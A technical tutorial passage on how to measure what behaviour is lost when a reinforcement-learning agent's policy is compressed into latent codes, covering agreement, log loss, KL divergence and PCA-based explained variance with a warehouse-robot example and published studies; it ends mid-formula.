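# Measuring how much behaviour is lost when an agent's policy is summarized by a few latent variables

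## Policies, latent summaries and what it means to lose behaviour

In reinforcement learning, an *agent* is a program that repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. Its *policy* gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, with too many parameters and possible inputs to inspect one by one. So researchers who want to compare agents, search among them or explain them often work with a much smaller *latent summary*, or *code*, such as a vector of three numbers or a symbol from a short list. "Latent" means that an algorithm infers the code from the agent's behaviour or parameters instead of observing it directly.

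An *encoder* turns the agent's behaviour into a code, and a *decoder* turns the code back into predicted behaviour. *Fidelity* is how closely the predicted behaviour matches the agent's actual behaviour. The summary has lost behaviour wherever the two differ.

### The warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot spends 90% of its time in an open aisle, 9% at a junction and 1% facing a person. An engineer summarizes each moment with one of two symbols, "aisle" or "not aisle", and the decoder maps "not aisle" to the action "turn".

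| Situation | Share of time | Robot's action | Code | Decoded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | 90% | Drive forward | aisle | Drive forward |
| Junction | 9% | Turn | not aisle | Turn |
| Facing a person | 1% | Brake | not aisle | Turn |

The braking is lost because a junction and a person share a symbol. A decoder that receives only the symbol cannot get both right every time, and this one favours the more common case.

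The percentages in the table are a *state distribution*: how often each state occurs in the data on which someone scores the summary. If the data are a log of the robot's own working day, they also estimate its *occupancy*, the distribution of states, or of state-action pairs, that a policy produces when it runs. The two can differ. An engineer could score the summary on staged scenes, half of them with a person in the way, and the robot's occupancy would stay as it was. Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, define the occupancy of state-action pairs as

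d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where t counts time steps and γ, a discount factor of at least 0 and less than 1, gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. With the dynamics and the starting states of the environment fixed, occupancy determines the policy: the share of a state-action pair, divided by the share of its state, gives back the probability of the action. (This is also what makes occupancy attractive as a target when the aim is to match whole trajectories.) The exception is a state that the policy never reaches, where the division is zero by zero. If the robot never met a person, its occupancy would leave open whether it brakes for one.

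### One code per state, or one code per policy

The robot's summary is a *state-level code*, in which each situation gets its own symbol and the decoder predicts the action from that symbol alone. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) built such codes for agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. A clustering algorithm sorted the internal features of each agent's network into 64 groups, called concepts, and a small new policy then learned to choose moves from the concept number alone. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) describes a more general scheme, in which a state can belong to several groups with different probabilities and a second encoder groups the actions too.

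A *policy-level code* is a single code for a whole policy, or for one checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent at some point in training). In Li and colleagues' model, the encoder reads a set of state-action pairs sampled from one policy and produces a single vector. The decoder takes that vector and the uncompressed current state, and returns a distribution over actions. In *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025), the encoder instead compresses the policy network's parameters into between 1 and 16 numbers, a ratio of up to 121,801 to 1, and the decoder generates a complete new network from those numbers.

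The same score supports different conclusions for state-level and policy-level codes. Suppose each reproduces 95% of an agent's actions. If the state-level decoder is well fitted, the remaining 5% come from moments when the encoder merged situations that call for different actions. The policy-level decoder receives the full state, so it can distinguish a person from a junction whatever the code contains. Its errors mean that the code, or the decoder's training, was not enough to identify which policy in a family the agent was following.

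The policy-level code may also contribute very little to the 95%. If every robot in a fleet drives forward in open aisles, the decoder can store that fact itself. If the family has only one member, the decoder can store the entire policy and score perfectly with a code of zero numbers. The length of a code is therefore uninformative without some limit on the decoder. An empty state-level code, by contrast, would make the decoder predict the same thing in every situation.

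Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Pravetz applied the Go method unchanged to the Atari game Breakout, where the right move depends on the ball's direction. The clusters grouped frames that had similar features but required opposite moves, and one agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. Tenedini and colleagues found the policy-level failure in Mountain Car, a simulated task with a car in a valley. Few of the policies used to train the encoder and decoder drove the car high up the slope, so such policies occupied only a small part of the resulting code space.

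### Four choices behind every fidelity score

The claim that a summary is "95% faithful" has no definite meaning until we specify the behaviour being compared, the states it is compared on, the distortion measure and the decoder.

The behaviour being compared can be as narrow as a single action. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) replaces game-playing networks with decision trees and regression models, and defines fidelity as the percentage of states in which the replacement and the original output the same action. Other comparisons use the full action probabilities or the trajectory that follows from them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns simplified causal models of neural networks, is stricter. It requires the simple model to match the network on ordinary inputs and also when an experimenter manipulates corresponding internal variables in both. The claim under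 test therefore includes the mapping between these variables.

Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, distinguishes three sets of states on which to score a readable model (the white box) of an opaque agent (the black box). They are the states the black box visits, the states the white box visits when it acts on its own, and states selected because they matter for a particular question. The second set drifts away from the first because different actions lead to different later states. Scores on the three sets will generally disagree, and some sets of states make the score uninformative. Qian and colleagues found that one of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took a single action throughout its recorded play, so every replacement matched it trivially, and they set the result aside. Likewise, a log of the warehouse robot's night shift, with no people on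 the floor, would show no loss of braking even if the summary had lost it.

*Distortion* is the numerical penalty that the evaluator assigns to a difference. Qian and colleagues count every mismatch equally. Tenedini and colleagues use the squared distance between action vectors, which suits continuous controls because a slightly different push on a joint gets only a small penalty. Neither measure reflects the consequences of an error. If every mismatch counts equally, turning towards a person when the robot should brake gets the same penalty as a wrong turn in an empty aisle. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) accepts that the interpreter's metric makes faithfulness "relative rather than absolute", and allows the metric to be stricter on the inputs that matter. This is reasonable if the evaluator publishes the metric with the score.

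How much behaviour a summary appears to lose can depend heavily on the decoder, the method used to reconstruct the policy from the summary. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. Their summaries consisted of example states and the agent's action in each, not latent codes, but the same reasoning applies. They reconstructed the rest of the policy in two ways: by imitation, which copies the action from similar states, and by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards the agent appears to pursue and then plans actions to obtain them. In a simulator of HIV treatment, the same summary gave 89% accuracy on unseen states under imitation and 44% under inverse reinforcement learning. In a grid navigation task, another summary gave 24% under imitation and 91% under inverse reinforcement learning.

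People can also act as decoders. Lage and colleagues asked 147 participants to predict an agent's actions from such summaries. In the HIV task, participants who received a summary chosen for imitation predicted 45% of the actions correctly, against 33% for the other type and 25% for random guessing. In the grid task, the type of summary made no significant difference (38% against 37%). The best matched computer decoders scored far higher than the participants on the same test states, so a trained decoder's fidelity score is poor evidence of how much a human reader will learn from the summary.

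### Fidelity to the agent and performance at the task

Performance is separate from fidelity and is usually measured by the *return*, the total reward that an agent collects over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. Bewley argues that researchers who mix return with fidelity end up unsure what they have evaluated. The argument starts from Zhou's 2004 work on extracting readable rules from neural networks. When the network is wrong on an input, the rules can copy the mistake, which raises fidelity and lowers accuracy, or correct it, which does the reverse. An engineer who intends to replace the network should want accuracy, while one who will keep it in service and needs to understand it should want fidelity. In the second case, rules that outperform the network are a bad result because they can hide its weaknesses. Bewley, following Zhou, sees no coherent compromise between the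 two aims.

The problem is worse for agents because there is usually no correct action to check against in each state, only the return at the end, and very different policies can earn the same return. High agreement with the original policy does not guarantee good performance either. Bewley cites decision trees fitted to car-driving policies, where the largest trees were over 99.9% accurate on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as effective at avoiding crashes.

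Qian and colleagues report a similar split in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. A decision tree agreed with one agent in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% and earned 198.4%. They respond by treating return as the primary measure and fidelity as a secondary diagnostic. On Bewley's distinction that ranking suits someone who wants a readable replacement for the agent. As an account of the agent, a model that earns nearly twice its return is wrong about something important. (The agent in question was one of the weaker ones, which makes a large percentage easier to reach.)

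Work on policy-level codes often relies on return as well. Li and colleagues test what they call the fidelity of policy reconstruction by running decoded policies and comparing returns. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the relative differences are mostly below 10%. Tenedini and colleagues train on differences between actions but report *performance recovery*, the return of decoded policies divided by that of the policies in the training collection. On a jumping task for the simulated robot Hopper, the average recovery was 3.83, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 9.32. A value above 1 is welcome for their purpose of finding good policies quickly in a small search space, but it cannot be read as the fraction of behaviour that the code preserved.

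Return is a limited check on fidelity. Two identical policies in the same environment have the same expected return, so a real difference in return proves that the summary lost some behaviour, but equal returns prove very little. In one of Pravetz's Go agents, the encoder assigned every board position in play to a single concept, so the code carried no information about the game. The policy built on that concept had one fixed response to every position, yet it still won 98% of its games. Pravetz suggests that the opponent, a standard Go engine designed for larger boards, can be exploited by consistent play on a 7×7 board.

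An explanation can also describe a formula faithfully when the formula fits the data poorly. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) evaluates verbal explanations of formulas that an algorithm had fitted to data. On one dataset, formulas accounted for as little as 12% of the variance, yet 90% of the explanation runs met the study's criterion for a faithful description.

### What a summary may leave out

A summary has to omit some detail, so omission is not necessarily a flaw. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI systems, lists parsimony among its criteria because an explanation succeeds only if people can grasp it. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) goes further and defines when a detail in a logic program can safely be removed or merged with another. The simplified program must reach the same conclusions, in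 simplified form, under a chosen set of scenarios. This is a good defence of omission, but it depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. Merging "person" with "junction" passes if the scenarios contain only aisles and junctions, but fails if even one scenario includes a person.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) distinguishes completeness from fidelity. A summary that leaves out detail is less complete, but it is still faithful if what remains is true. A coarser restatement is acceptable if it keeps the structure that matters for decisions and is marked as approximate, but the higher the stakes, the less coarse it can be. The robot's symbol "not aisle" is incomplete, but it is true both at a junction and in front of a person. The error occurs when the decoder turns this symbol into "turn" without indicating that it is a guess.

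Omission is therefore acceptable when the user knows how much is missing and where. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) calls it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits users cannot understand, and recommends judging a method along the whole range from the simplest description to the most complete. Users also need to know more than how often the missing behaviour occurs, because rarer behaviour can matter more. When Pravetz replaced the moves tied to the most frequent Go concept, active in 33.0% of states, with random legal ones, the win rate fell by 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for a concept active in 15.4% of states lowered it by 48.2 points. The robot's two-symbol summary would be good enough for someone estimating traffic in the aisles if it came with a note that "not aisle" includes the 1% of the time when the robot faces a person and brakes, but a safety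 inspector would need a third symbol for that case.

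## Predicting the agent's actions from the summary

The most direct test of a summary is to take a set of states, decode an action for each one and count how often it matches the agent's. The resulting fraction is the *top-action agreement*:

A = Σₛ μ(s) · 1[â(s) = a(s)]

Here μ(s) is the fraction of the scoring data in state s, a(s) is the agent's most probable action in that state, and â(s) is the decoder's. The bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. Agreement suits an agent that chooses from a short list of actions and always takes the same action in a given state.

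The two-symbol summary of the warehouse robot predicts 99% of its actions correctly, missing only the braking. But a decoder that receives no code and always predicts "drive forward" is already correct 90% of the time.

### Baselines and rare actions

A baseline-corrected score removes this head start. If A₀ is the agreement of the best constant guess, the corrected score is

(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀) = (0.99 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.90.

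The summary therefore eliminates 90% of the mismatches from the constant guess. If an agent always takes the same action, like the Ms. Pac-Man agent that Qian and colleagues excluded, A₀ is 1 and the fraction is zero divided by zero.

A policy-level code needs a higher baseline because its decoder also receives the state. Suppose half the robots in a fleet brake for people, the other half turn, and they behave identically in the 99% of states where no person is present. A decoder with a blank code can predict "brake" whenever a person is present and average 99.5% agreement across the fleet. The code can add at most the remaining 0.5 percentage points, so A₀ should be 0.995 here.

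Even the corrected score of 0.90 doesn't show that predictions from the two-symbol summary never include braking. The evaluator has to score each action separately to see this. Agreement is 100% when the robot drives forward, 100% when it turns and 0% when it brakes. The *balanced score* is the average of these three percentages.

| Score | Always "drive forward" | Two-symbol summary |
|---|---|---|
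| Agreement | 90% | 99% |
| Baseline-corrected agreement | 0 | 0.90 |
| Balanced score | 33% | 67% |
| Agreement when the robot brakes | 0% | 0% |

The balanced score gives every action the same weight, no matter how rarely the agent takes it. This works well with three actions, but with 200, some of which occur only once or twice in the log, a few chance matches can move the average a lot. A list of per-action scores, with the number of examples beside each, is then more useful.

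### Log loss and divergence

Agreement depends only on the decoder's top action. For the symbol "not aisle", one decoder might give turning a probability of 100%, while another gives turning 90% and braking 10%, the true shares of those actions outside the aisles. Both have 99% agreement, but only the second shows that the robot might brake.

*Expected log loss* distinguishes them. It is the average number of bits by which the agent's actions surprise the decoder:

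L = −Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ π(a | s) log₂ π̂(a | s),

where π̂ is the decoder's probability. The first decoder gives braking zero probability, and −log₂ 0 is infinite, so its average loss is infinite even though the robot brakes only 1% of the time. The second loses 0.152 bits at each junction and 3.322 bits each time the robot faces a person:

0.09 × 0.152 + 0.01 × 3.322 ≈ 0.047 bits a step.

About 70% of this loss comes from the 1% of the time when the robot faces a person. For comparison, a decoder that uses only the overall frequencies of the three actions, without the code, loses 0.516 bits a step.

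An evaluator can avoid an infinite loss by giving every action a small minimum probability, but then the minimum largely determines the score. With a minimum of one in a thousand, the first decoder's loss is about 0.10 bits a step. With one in a million, it is 0.20 bits, still less than half the loss with no code, even though the decoder practically rules out braking. Evaluators should therefore report the minimum with the score.

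Log loss is the natural choice when the evaluator has a log of the agent's actions and no access to its probabilities, because the average of −log₂ π̂ over the logged actions estimates it. If the probabilities are available, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) is better. In a given state it is

D(π ‖ π̂) = Σₐ π(a | s) log₂ [π(a | s) / π̂(a | s)],

which the evaluator then averages over states. It equals the log loss minus the entropy of the agent's own choices, that is, the part of the surprise that no decoder could remove. An exact copy always scores zero. The warehouse robot does not randomize, so for it the two measures are equal.

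The order of the two policies matters, because the divergence is infinite if the first policy sometimes takes an action that the second rules out. With the agent first, as above, the second decoder scores 0.047 bits. With the decoder first, its score is infinite, because it gives braking a 10% chance at junctions, where the robot never brakes. To measure what behaviour a summary has lost, the agent should come first. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compares methods of *distillation*, which trains a new policy to copy an existing one, and covers both losses with the original policy first and losses with the copy first.

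Some agents don't produce action probabilities. A deep Q-network, for example, estimates a *Q-value* for each action, which is the expected discounted reward after taking it, and picks the action with the highest value. Researchers turn these values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is a temperature they choose. If two actions have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 52% and 48%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives the first more than 99.99%, although the agent always takes the first action. A KL score for such an agent therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the temperature. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies a temperature to the original agent's Q-values but not to the copy's, and follows earlier advice to keep it low so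 that differences between actions stand out.

*Policy Distillation* (2015) compared three training losses on four Atari games. Squared error on the Q-values did poorly, in part because the original agent's estimates contain errors. Log loss on the single best action risked amplifying noise in that agent's choices. KL divergence after a softmax produced the best players, which beat the agents they copied on most games. This is good evidence for KL as a training loss but weaker evidence for it as a measure of fidelity, since the study ranked the losses by how well the copies played.

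### Agents that randomize

Suppose now that the robot chooses at random at junctions and turns left 60% of the time and right 40%. If the evaluator compares decoded actions with those in a log, no decoder can expect to match more than 60% of the turns. The ceiling on agreement is

Σₛ μ(s) maxₐ π(a | s) = 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.60 + 0.01 = 96.4%.

A decoder reaches this ceiling by always turning left at junctions. An exact copy of the robot turns left 60% of the time and right 40%, so it matches the log at a junction with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% and agrees with it on 95.7% of all steps. Agreement therefore ranks a perfect copy below a decoder that never turns right. KL divergence ranks them correctly, since it is zero for the copy and infinite for the other decoder. Log loss does too, but the copy's score is 0.087 bits per step rather than zero, which is the entropy of the robot's own actions.

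One way around the ceiling is to compare the decoder with a derandomized version of the agent that always takes its most probable action. Agreement can then reach 100%, but only with the derandomized agent. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which fits readable lists of rules to trained agents, measures disagreement in this way and states that a rule list that matches the derandomized agent perfectly can still differ from the randomizing agent in both behaviour and return. The derandomized agent may earn more or less than the original, because the action an agent takes most often need not be the most valuable one.

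### Continuous actions

If an action is a force or a steering angle, exact matches almost never occur, so agreement is useless. The standard alternative is *squared error*, the average over states of ‖a(s) − â(s)‖². When both policies add normally distributed noise with the same standard deviation σ to their actions, the KL divergence is the squared error divided by 2σ² (in nats, not bits). Squared error is appropriate when nearby actions have similar effects and the agent's choices cluster around one value. The evaluator also has to put the components of the action on a common scale, or a motor whose values are numerically larger will dominate the error.

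Squared error fails when the agent has two distinct options. For example, a robot might pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1) with equal probability. The single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0, which is straight into the obstacle. Its expected error is 1, while always predicting "left" has an expected error of 2, even though the robot goes left half the time. When a policy randomizes between options like these, the evaluator should compare whole distributions with log loss or KL divergence. According to *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), KL is the more common loss for copying randomizing policies.

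The same problem appears when researchers treat the numbers that label discrete actions as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine, so averaging "left" and "right" gives "main". Qian and colleagues fitted linear regressions to action numbers and rounded the result. In RoadRunner, an Atari game with 18 actions, the resulting policies earned essentially no reward. In LunarLander, one of them had a return of −258.1% of the original agent's, while a logistic regression, which predicts a probability for each action, reached 99.1% with the same agent.

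Small errors at each step can also hide a change in how the agent behaves over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a decision tree to a network that balances a pole on a cart. On a fixed set of states, the tree's forces were close to the network's. Over time, however, the network made fine adjustments, while the tree switched rapidly between extremes. This difference could matter for wear on the motor, but a squared error averaged over separate states does not show it.

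### Which states to score

All of these measures contain the state distribution μ, and the robot's score shows how much depends on it.

On the robot's own working day, agreement is 99%. If the three situations are equally common in the test set, it falls to 67%, which equals the balanced score only because each situation has its own action. A third option is to let the decoded policy control the robot and score it on the states it visits. Suppose that turning leaves the person in the robot's path, so that the decoded policy spends 5% of its time facing people. Its agreement across all the states it visits is then 95%. If turning instead takes the robot away from people, so that it faces them only 0.5% of the time, agreement rises to 99.5%, even though the same decoder makes the same mistake.

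The right choice depends on the purpose of the measurement. The states the agent itself visits are right for describing what it ordinarily does. The states the decoded policy visits matter if someone intends to run it, because its errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations and accumulate there. Equal weights are useful for finding gaps in the summary, but they require a sensible list of situations. For an agent that sees camera images, a uniform distribution over all possible images would be almost entirely noise.

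Czarnecki and colleagues tested how much the source of the states matters when one policy learns to copy another. They generated 1,000 random grid worlds, trained an agent in each, and then trained copies on states from three sources: the agent's own movements, the copy's movements, and random movements. They scored each copy on several state distributions. Copies trained on states from their own movements matched the agent better on the states they visited. They also explain why the agent's own states can be a poor test. An almost deterministic agent visits only a small part of the environment, even if it learned during training how to act in the rest, so a copy scored only on that part may have lost the agent's behaviour elsewhere without this affecting its score.

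Some researchers choose states near a change of action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) built readable versions of Ms. Pac-Man agents from 36 states on the boundaries between clusters that stood for different actions. These states show where the agent's action changes, but 36 of them cannot represent 1,000 games. Qian, Zhao and a third researcher later switched to fitting every state the agent visits.

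### What policy-extraction studies report

*Policy extraction* fits a readable model, often a decision tree, to the decisions of a trained network. A tree is a state-level code in the sense used here because each leaf is a symbol, and the decoder looks up the action assigned to that leaf. These codes can be long, since a tree can have hundreds or thousands of leaves.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, the best-known method. The paper begins by proving that agreement with the best policy can rank policies in the wrong order. The example is a corridor with a large reward near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. A policy that always goes left misses the one place where it should leave the corridor to collect the large reward, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right earns almost the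 maximum. With a time limit of 30 steps, the policy that goes left agrees with the best policy in 97% of the states on its route, and the policy that goes right agrees in 3%.

VIPER therefore trains its trees with extra weight on states where the worst action would lose the most reward. In a version of Pong where the agent receives positions and speeds instead of pixels, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score. DAgger, an older method that trains the tree on states the tree itself visits and counts every mismatch equally, needed 7,967 nodes. In HalfCheetah, a VIPER tree earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues judged their trees by reward and size, which suited their goal of building a replacement controller whose safety they could prove. These figures don't show how often a tree and its network choose the same action.

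*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also compares the returns of seven networks with those of the trees fitted to them. In LunarLander, the tree's return was 233 and the network's was 149. In HalfCheetah, they were 5,023 and 8,898. Gaps this large suggest that the trees behave differently from the networks, but they don't show in which states.

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) object in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that methods such as VIPER explain the original agent less well because they optimize for reward. Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the readable model's action probabilities differ from the agent's. They tested it on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. For each method, they ran ten training sessions, stopped collecting data at 30,000 points, and measured agreement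 over 20 rounds of play. Their formula for agreement uses the states the original agent visits. The table gives their results for a battle with three marines and one with eight.

| Method and model | Agreement, 3 marines | Win rate, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Win rate, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
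| FIPE, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the small battle, FIPE clearly improves agreement. In the larger one, agreement differs by at most 2.6 percentage points across the five models, but their win rates range from 0.7% to 78.8%, and the model with the highest agreement wins less than a quarter of its games. Perhaps most of the agreement comes from routine moves that any model gets right, or the models differ in a few decisive states. Per-action scores and a constant-guess baseline would help distinguish these explanations. Liu and colleagues also combine agreement and normalized reward into a single average, the kind of compromise that Bewley considers incoherent.

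Agreement can be much higher. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) fitted trees to networks that coordinate teams of simulated drones. They trained the trees on 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and tested them on 20,000 others. Agreement was 97.9%, plus or minus 1.2 points, when the trees received hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages from neighbouring drones. It was 78.2% when they received the raw observations. Part of this gap may arise because the raw observations cover position, velocity and local sensing, while the networks also act on messages. A tree that does not receive the messages cannot predict the actions that depend on them. The higher agreement required large trees, with about 1,800 leaves for each drone at a depth of 15.

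In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree with at most 100 leaves to imitate an agent. The agent is a network that randomizes its choice among 219 ways of switching connections in a small simulated power grid. They recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and sampled three of the agent's actions in each. On test states, the tree chose the agent's most probable action 78.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a forest of 100 larger trees. They suggest the forest probably did worse because it smoothed over conflicting actions sampled from the same state, while the small tree kept to the most common action.

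In 99.9% of the test states, the tree's choice was among the agent's three most probable actions. This test is easy to pass because two actions dominate the agent's behaviour. The paper also gives enough information to estimate a rough baseline. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always predicts the same action. If the test states have a similar mix, always predicting this action would match the agent's choice at least 67.9% of the time (the tree's 78.3% agreement minus the 10.4% of samples in other leaves). The tree's baseline-corrected score would then be at most 0.32.

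The tree also kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, against 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network's randomness sometimes leads it to a bad action, which the deterministic tree avoids. If so, the tree does better partly because it has lost that randomness. When the researchers scrambled the inputs one at a time, they found that the network's choices depended mainly on how heavily each line was loaded, and the tree's mainly on how the grid was connected. The tree usually picks the network's preferred action in the states they tested, but it could go wrong if a familiar arrangement of connections occurred with unfamiliar loads.

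## How much behavioural variance a summary explains

Agreement and KL divergence score one policy at a time, but a policy-level code usually has to cover a family of policies or all the checkpoints of a training run. *Explained behavioural variance* is the percentage of the variation among these policies that the code reproduces.

### The behaviour matrix

The calculation starts from a matrix with one row for each policy or checkpoint and one column for each state-action pair. Row i holds the action probabilities πᵢ(a | s) of policy i. For a warehouse robot with three states and three actions, each row has nine entries. For an agent that observes camera images, the columns have to come from a sample of states that is the same for every policy.

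Let π̄ be the average of all the rows and π̂ᵢ the row that the decoder produces from the code of policy i. The explained variance is 1 minus the residual variance divided by the total variance:

EV = 1 − [Σᵢ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ (πᵢ(a | s) − π̂ᵢ(a | s))²] / [Σᵢ Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ (πᵢ(a | s) − π̄(a | s))²]

As before, μ(s) is the weight of state s in the scoring data. The baseline is a decoder that ignores the code and always returns the average policy, which scores zero. Behaviour that every policy shares adds nothing to the total. For example, if the robots spend 90% of their working time in open aisles and all drive forward there, that time has no effect on the score.

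*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the linear code of k numbers that explains the most variance for the policies in the matrix. It has four steps.

1. Subtract the column averages and multiply each column by √μ(s). Call the result X, with n rows.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (n − 1), which records how each pair of columns varies together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first. These are the principal components. Each is a fixed pattern of changes in the action probabilities, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the policies along that pattern.
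4. Record each policy's position along the first k components. These k numbers are its code. To decode them, multiply each component by its number, add the results, divide by √μ(s) and add the column averages back.

The explained variance is then the sum of the first k eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. The decoded probabilities in each state add up to one, but some can be negative or greater than one, so anyone running a decoded policy has to correct them first.

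The meaning of a PCA of an agent depends on what each row represents. *Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models* (2024) applies PCA to states and actions collected by one policy, with a row for each observation. Such an analysis describes how situations vary while one agent acts, so it doesn't show how policies differ.

### Four robots, one component

An example is a fleet of four warehouse robots, one for each combination of two habits. Each robot either turns or drives on at a junction, and either brakes or drives on when facing a person. The table gives the four columns of the behaviour matrix that vary.

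| Robot | Junction: turn | Junction: drive on | Person: brake | Person: drive on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every column averages 0.5, so every entry is 0.5 away from its average. The squared deviations, summed over four robots and two columns for each situation, come to 2 at junctions and 2 in front of people. Weighting these sums by how often each situation occurs gives 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The first principal component is therefore the difference between turning and driving on at junctions, and it explains 0.18 / 0.20 = 90% of the variance.

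That component contains no information about braking. The decoder predicts the right action for all four robots at junctions, but it gives each one a 50% chance of braking in front of a person, and none of them brakes with that probability.

Without the weights, turning and braking contribute equally, and one component explains 50% of the variance. That component could be turning, braking or any mixture of the two, and which one the software returns is arbitrary. An equal mixture places A at one end, D at the other, and B and C together in the middle. It reproduces A and D perfectly and decodes B and C as the average robot, so it also explains 50%, but its pattern of errors is quite different from that of turning or braking alone.

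An engineer could instead count each moment in front of a person as 100 times as important as its frequency suggests. The weights are then 0.09 and 1, so the first component is braking, which explains 92% of the variance.

| Weight on junctions | Weight on people | First component | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | Turning | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | Tie | 50% |
| 0.09 | 1 | Braking | 92% |

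The robots are the same in all three rows. The percentage of variance explained depends on the weights as much as on the policies, so it can't be interpreted unless the weights are reported too.

Published studies often weight the features as a routine step in preparing the data. *WATERFALL* (2026) compares candidate policies by features such as episode length, the number of distinct states seen and the fraction of time spent on each action. It rescales every feature to the same variance before the PCA, which is the equal-weights option. A feature that hardly differs between policies then counts as much as one that differs greatly.

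The share of variance explained also depends on the choice of columns. *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition* (2022) describes a trained agent that evades different teams of pursuers. The researchers divided the arena into a grid, counted how often the evader was in each cell, and applied PCA to the counts. The components explained over 95% of the variance with a 5 × 5 grid and progressively less with 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 grids, which the researchers took as a reason to use the coarsest grid. But a coarse grid discards differences in movement before PCA is applied, so the total variance doesn't include them. The higher percentage is therefore not evidence that the summary preserves more of what the evader did.

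Percentages from different families also have different totals, because each is a share of its own group's variance. In *Who Owns That?* (2026), a study of judgements about ownership, 14 components explained 80% of the variance among language models and 18 explained 80% among people. If the models differ from one another much less than people do, the unexplained 20% is less variation in behaviour for the models than for people.

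### New policies and new states

The figures so far were calculated on the same policies that determined the components. With n policies, n − 1 components always explain 100% of the variance, however complicated the behaviour, so a high score in a small family may mean very little. Successive checkpoints of one run can be especially misleading, because even a random walk can produce a few dominant components. It is fairer to compute the average row and the components from some policies and measure how much variance they explain in others.

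Suppose a fifth robot brakes for people and also brakes at junctions. Two components explain 100% of the original fleet. But none of the four robots ever braked at a junction, so neither component includes that action. The new robot's squared distance from the fleet average is 0.135 at junctions and 0.005 in front of people, and the components recover only the second part:

0.005 / (0.135 + 0.005) ≈ 4%.

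Held-out states need a different procedure, because PCA makes no prediction for a column that was not in the matrix. One option is a decoder that takes the state as an input, like Li and colleagues' model. Another is to compute the components from all the columns, then hide some columns for a new policy. The evaluator estimates the policy's code from the visible columns and uses it to predict the hidden ones.

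Prediction on hidden states fails completely for the four robots. An inspector who sees a new robot only at junctions can estimate its turning component, but turning and braking are unrelated in this fleet, so the best estimate of the chance that it brakes in front of a person is still 50%. If the fleet had contained only A and D, the robots that turn would also be the ones that brake, and one number estimated at junctions would predict both habits. The held-out score on hidden states therefore measures whether behaviour in one situation helps predict behaviour in another, which the ordinary score does not measure.

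### Truncated policies in a kernel space

An early attempt to compress policies by dropping components is Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. They worked on one policy at a time, so their components describe variation across states and actions and not across a family. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space is a space of functions that comes with a particular way of measuring distances between them. Each policy in it is a weighted sum of basis functions,

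π(a | s) = Σₖ ξₖ ωₖ(s, a),

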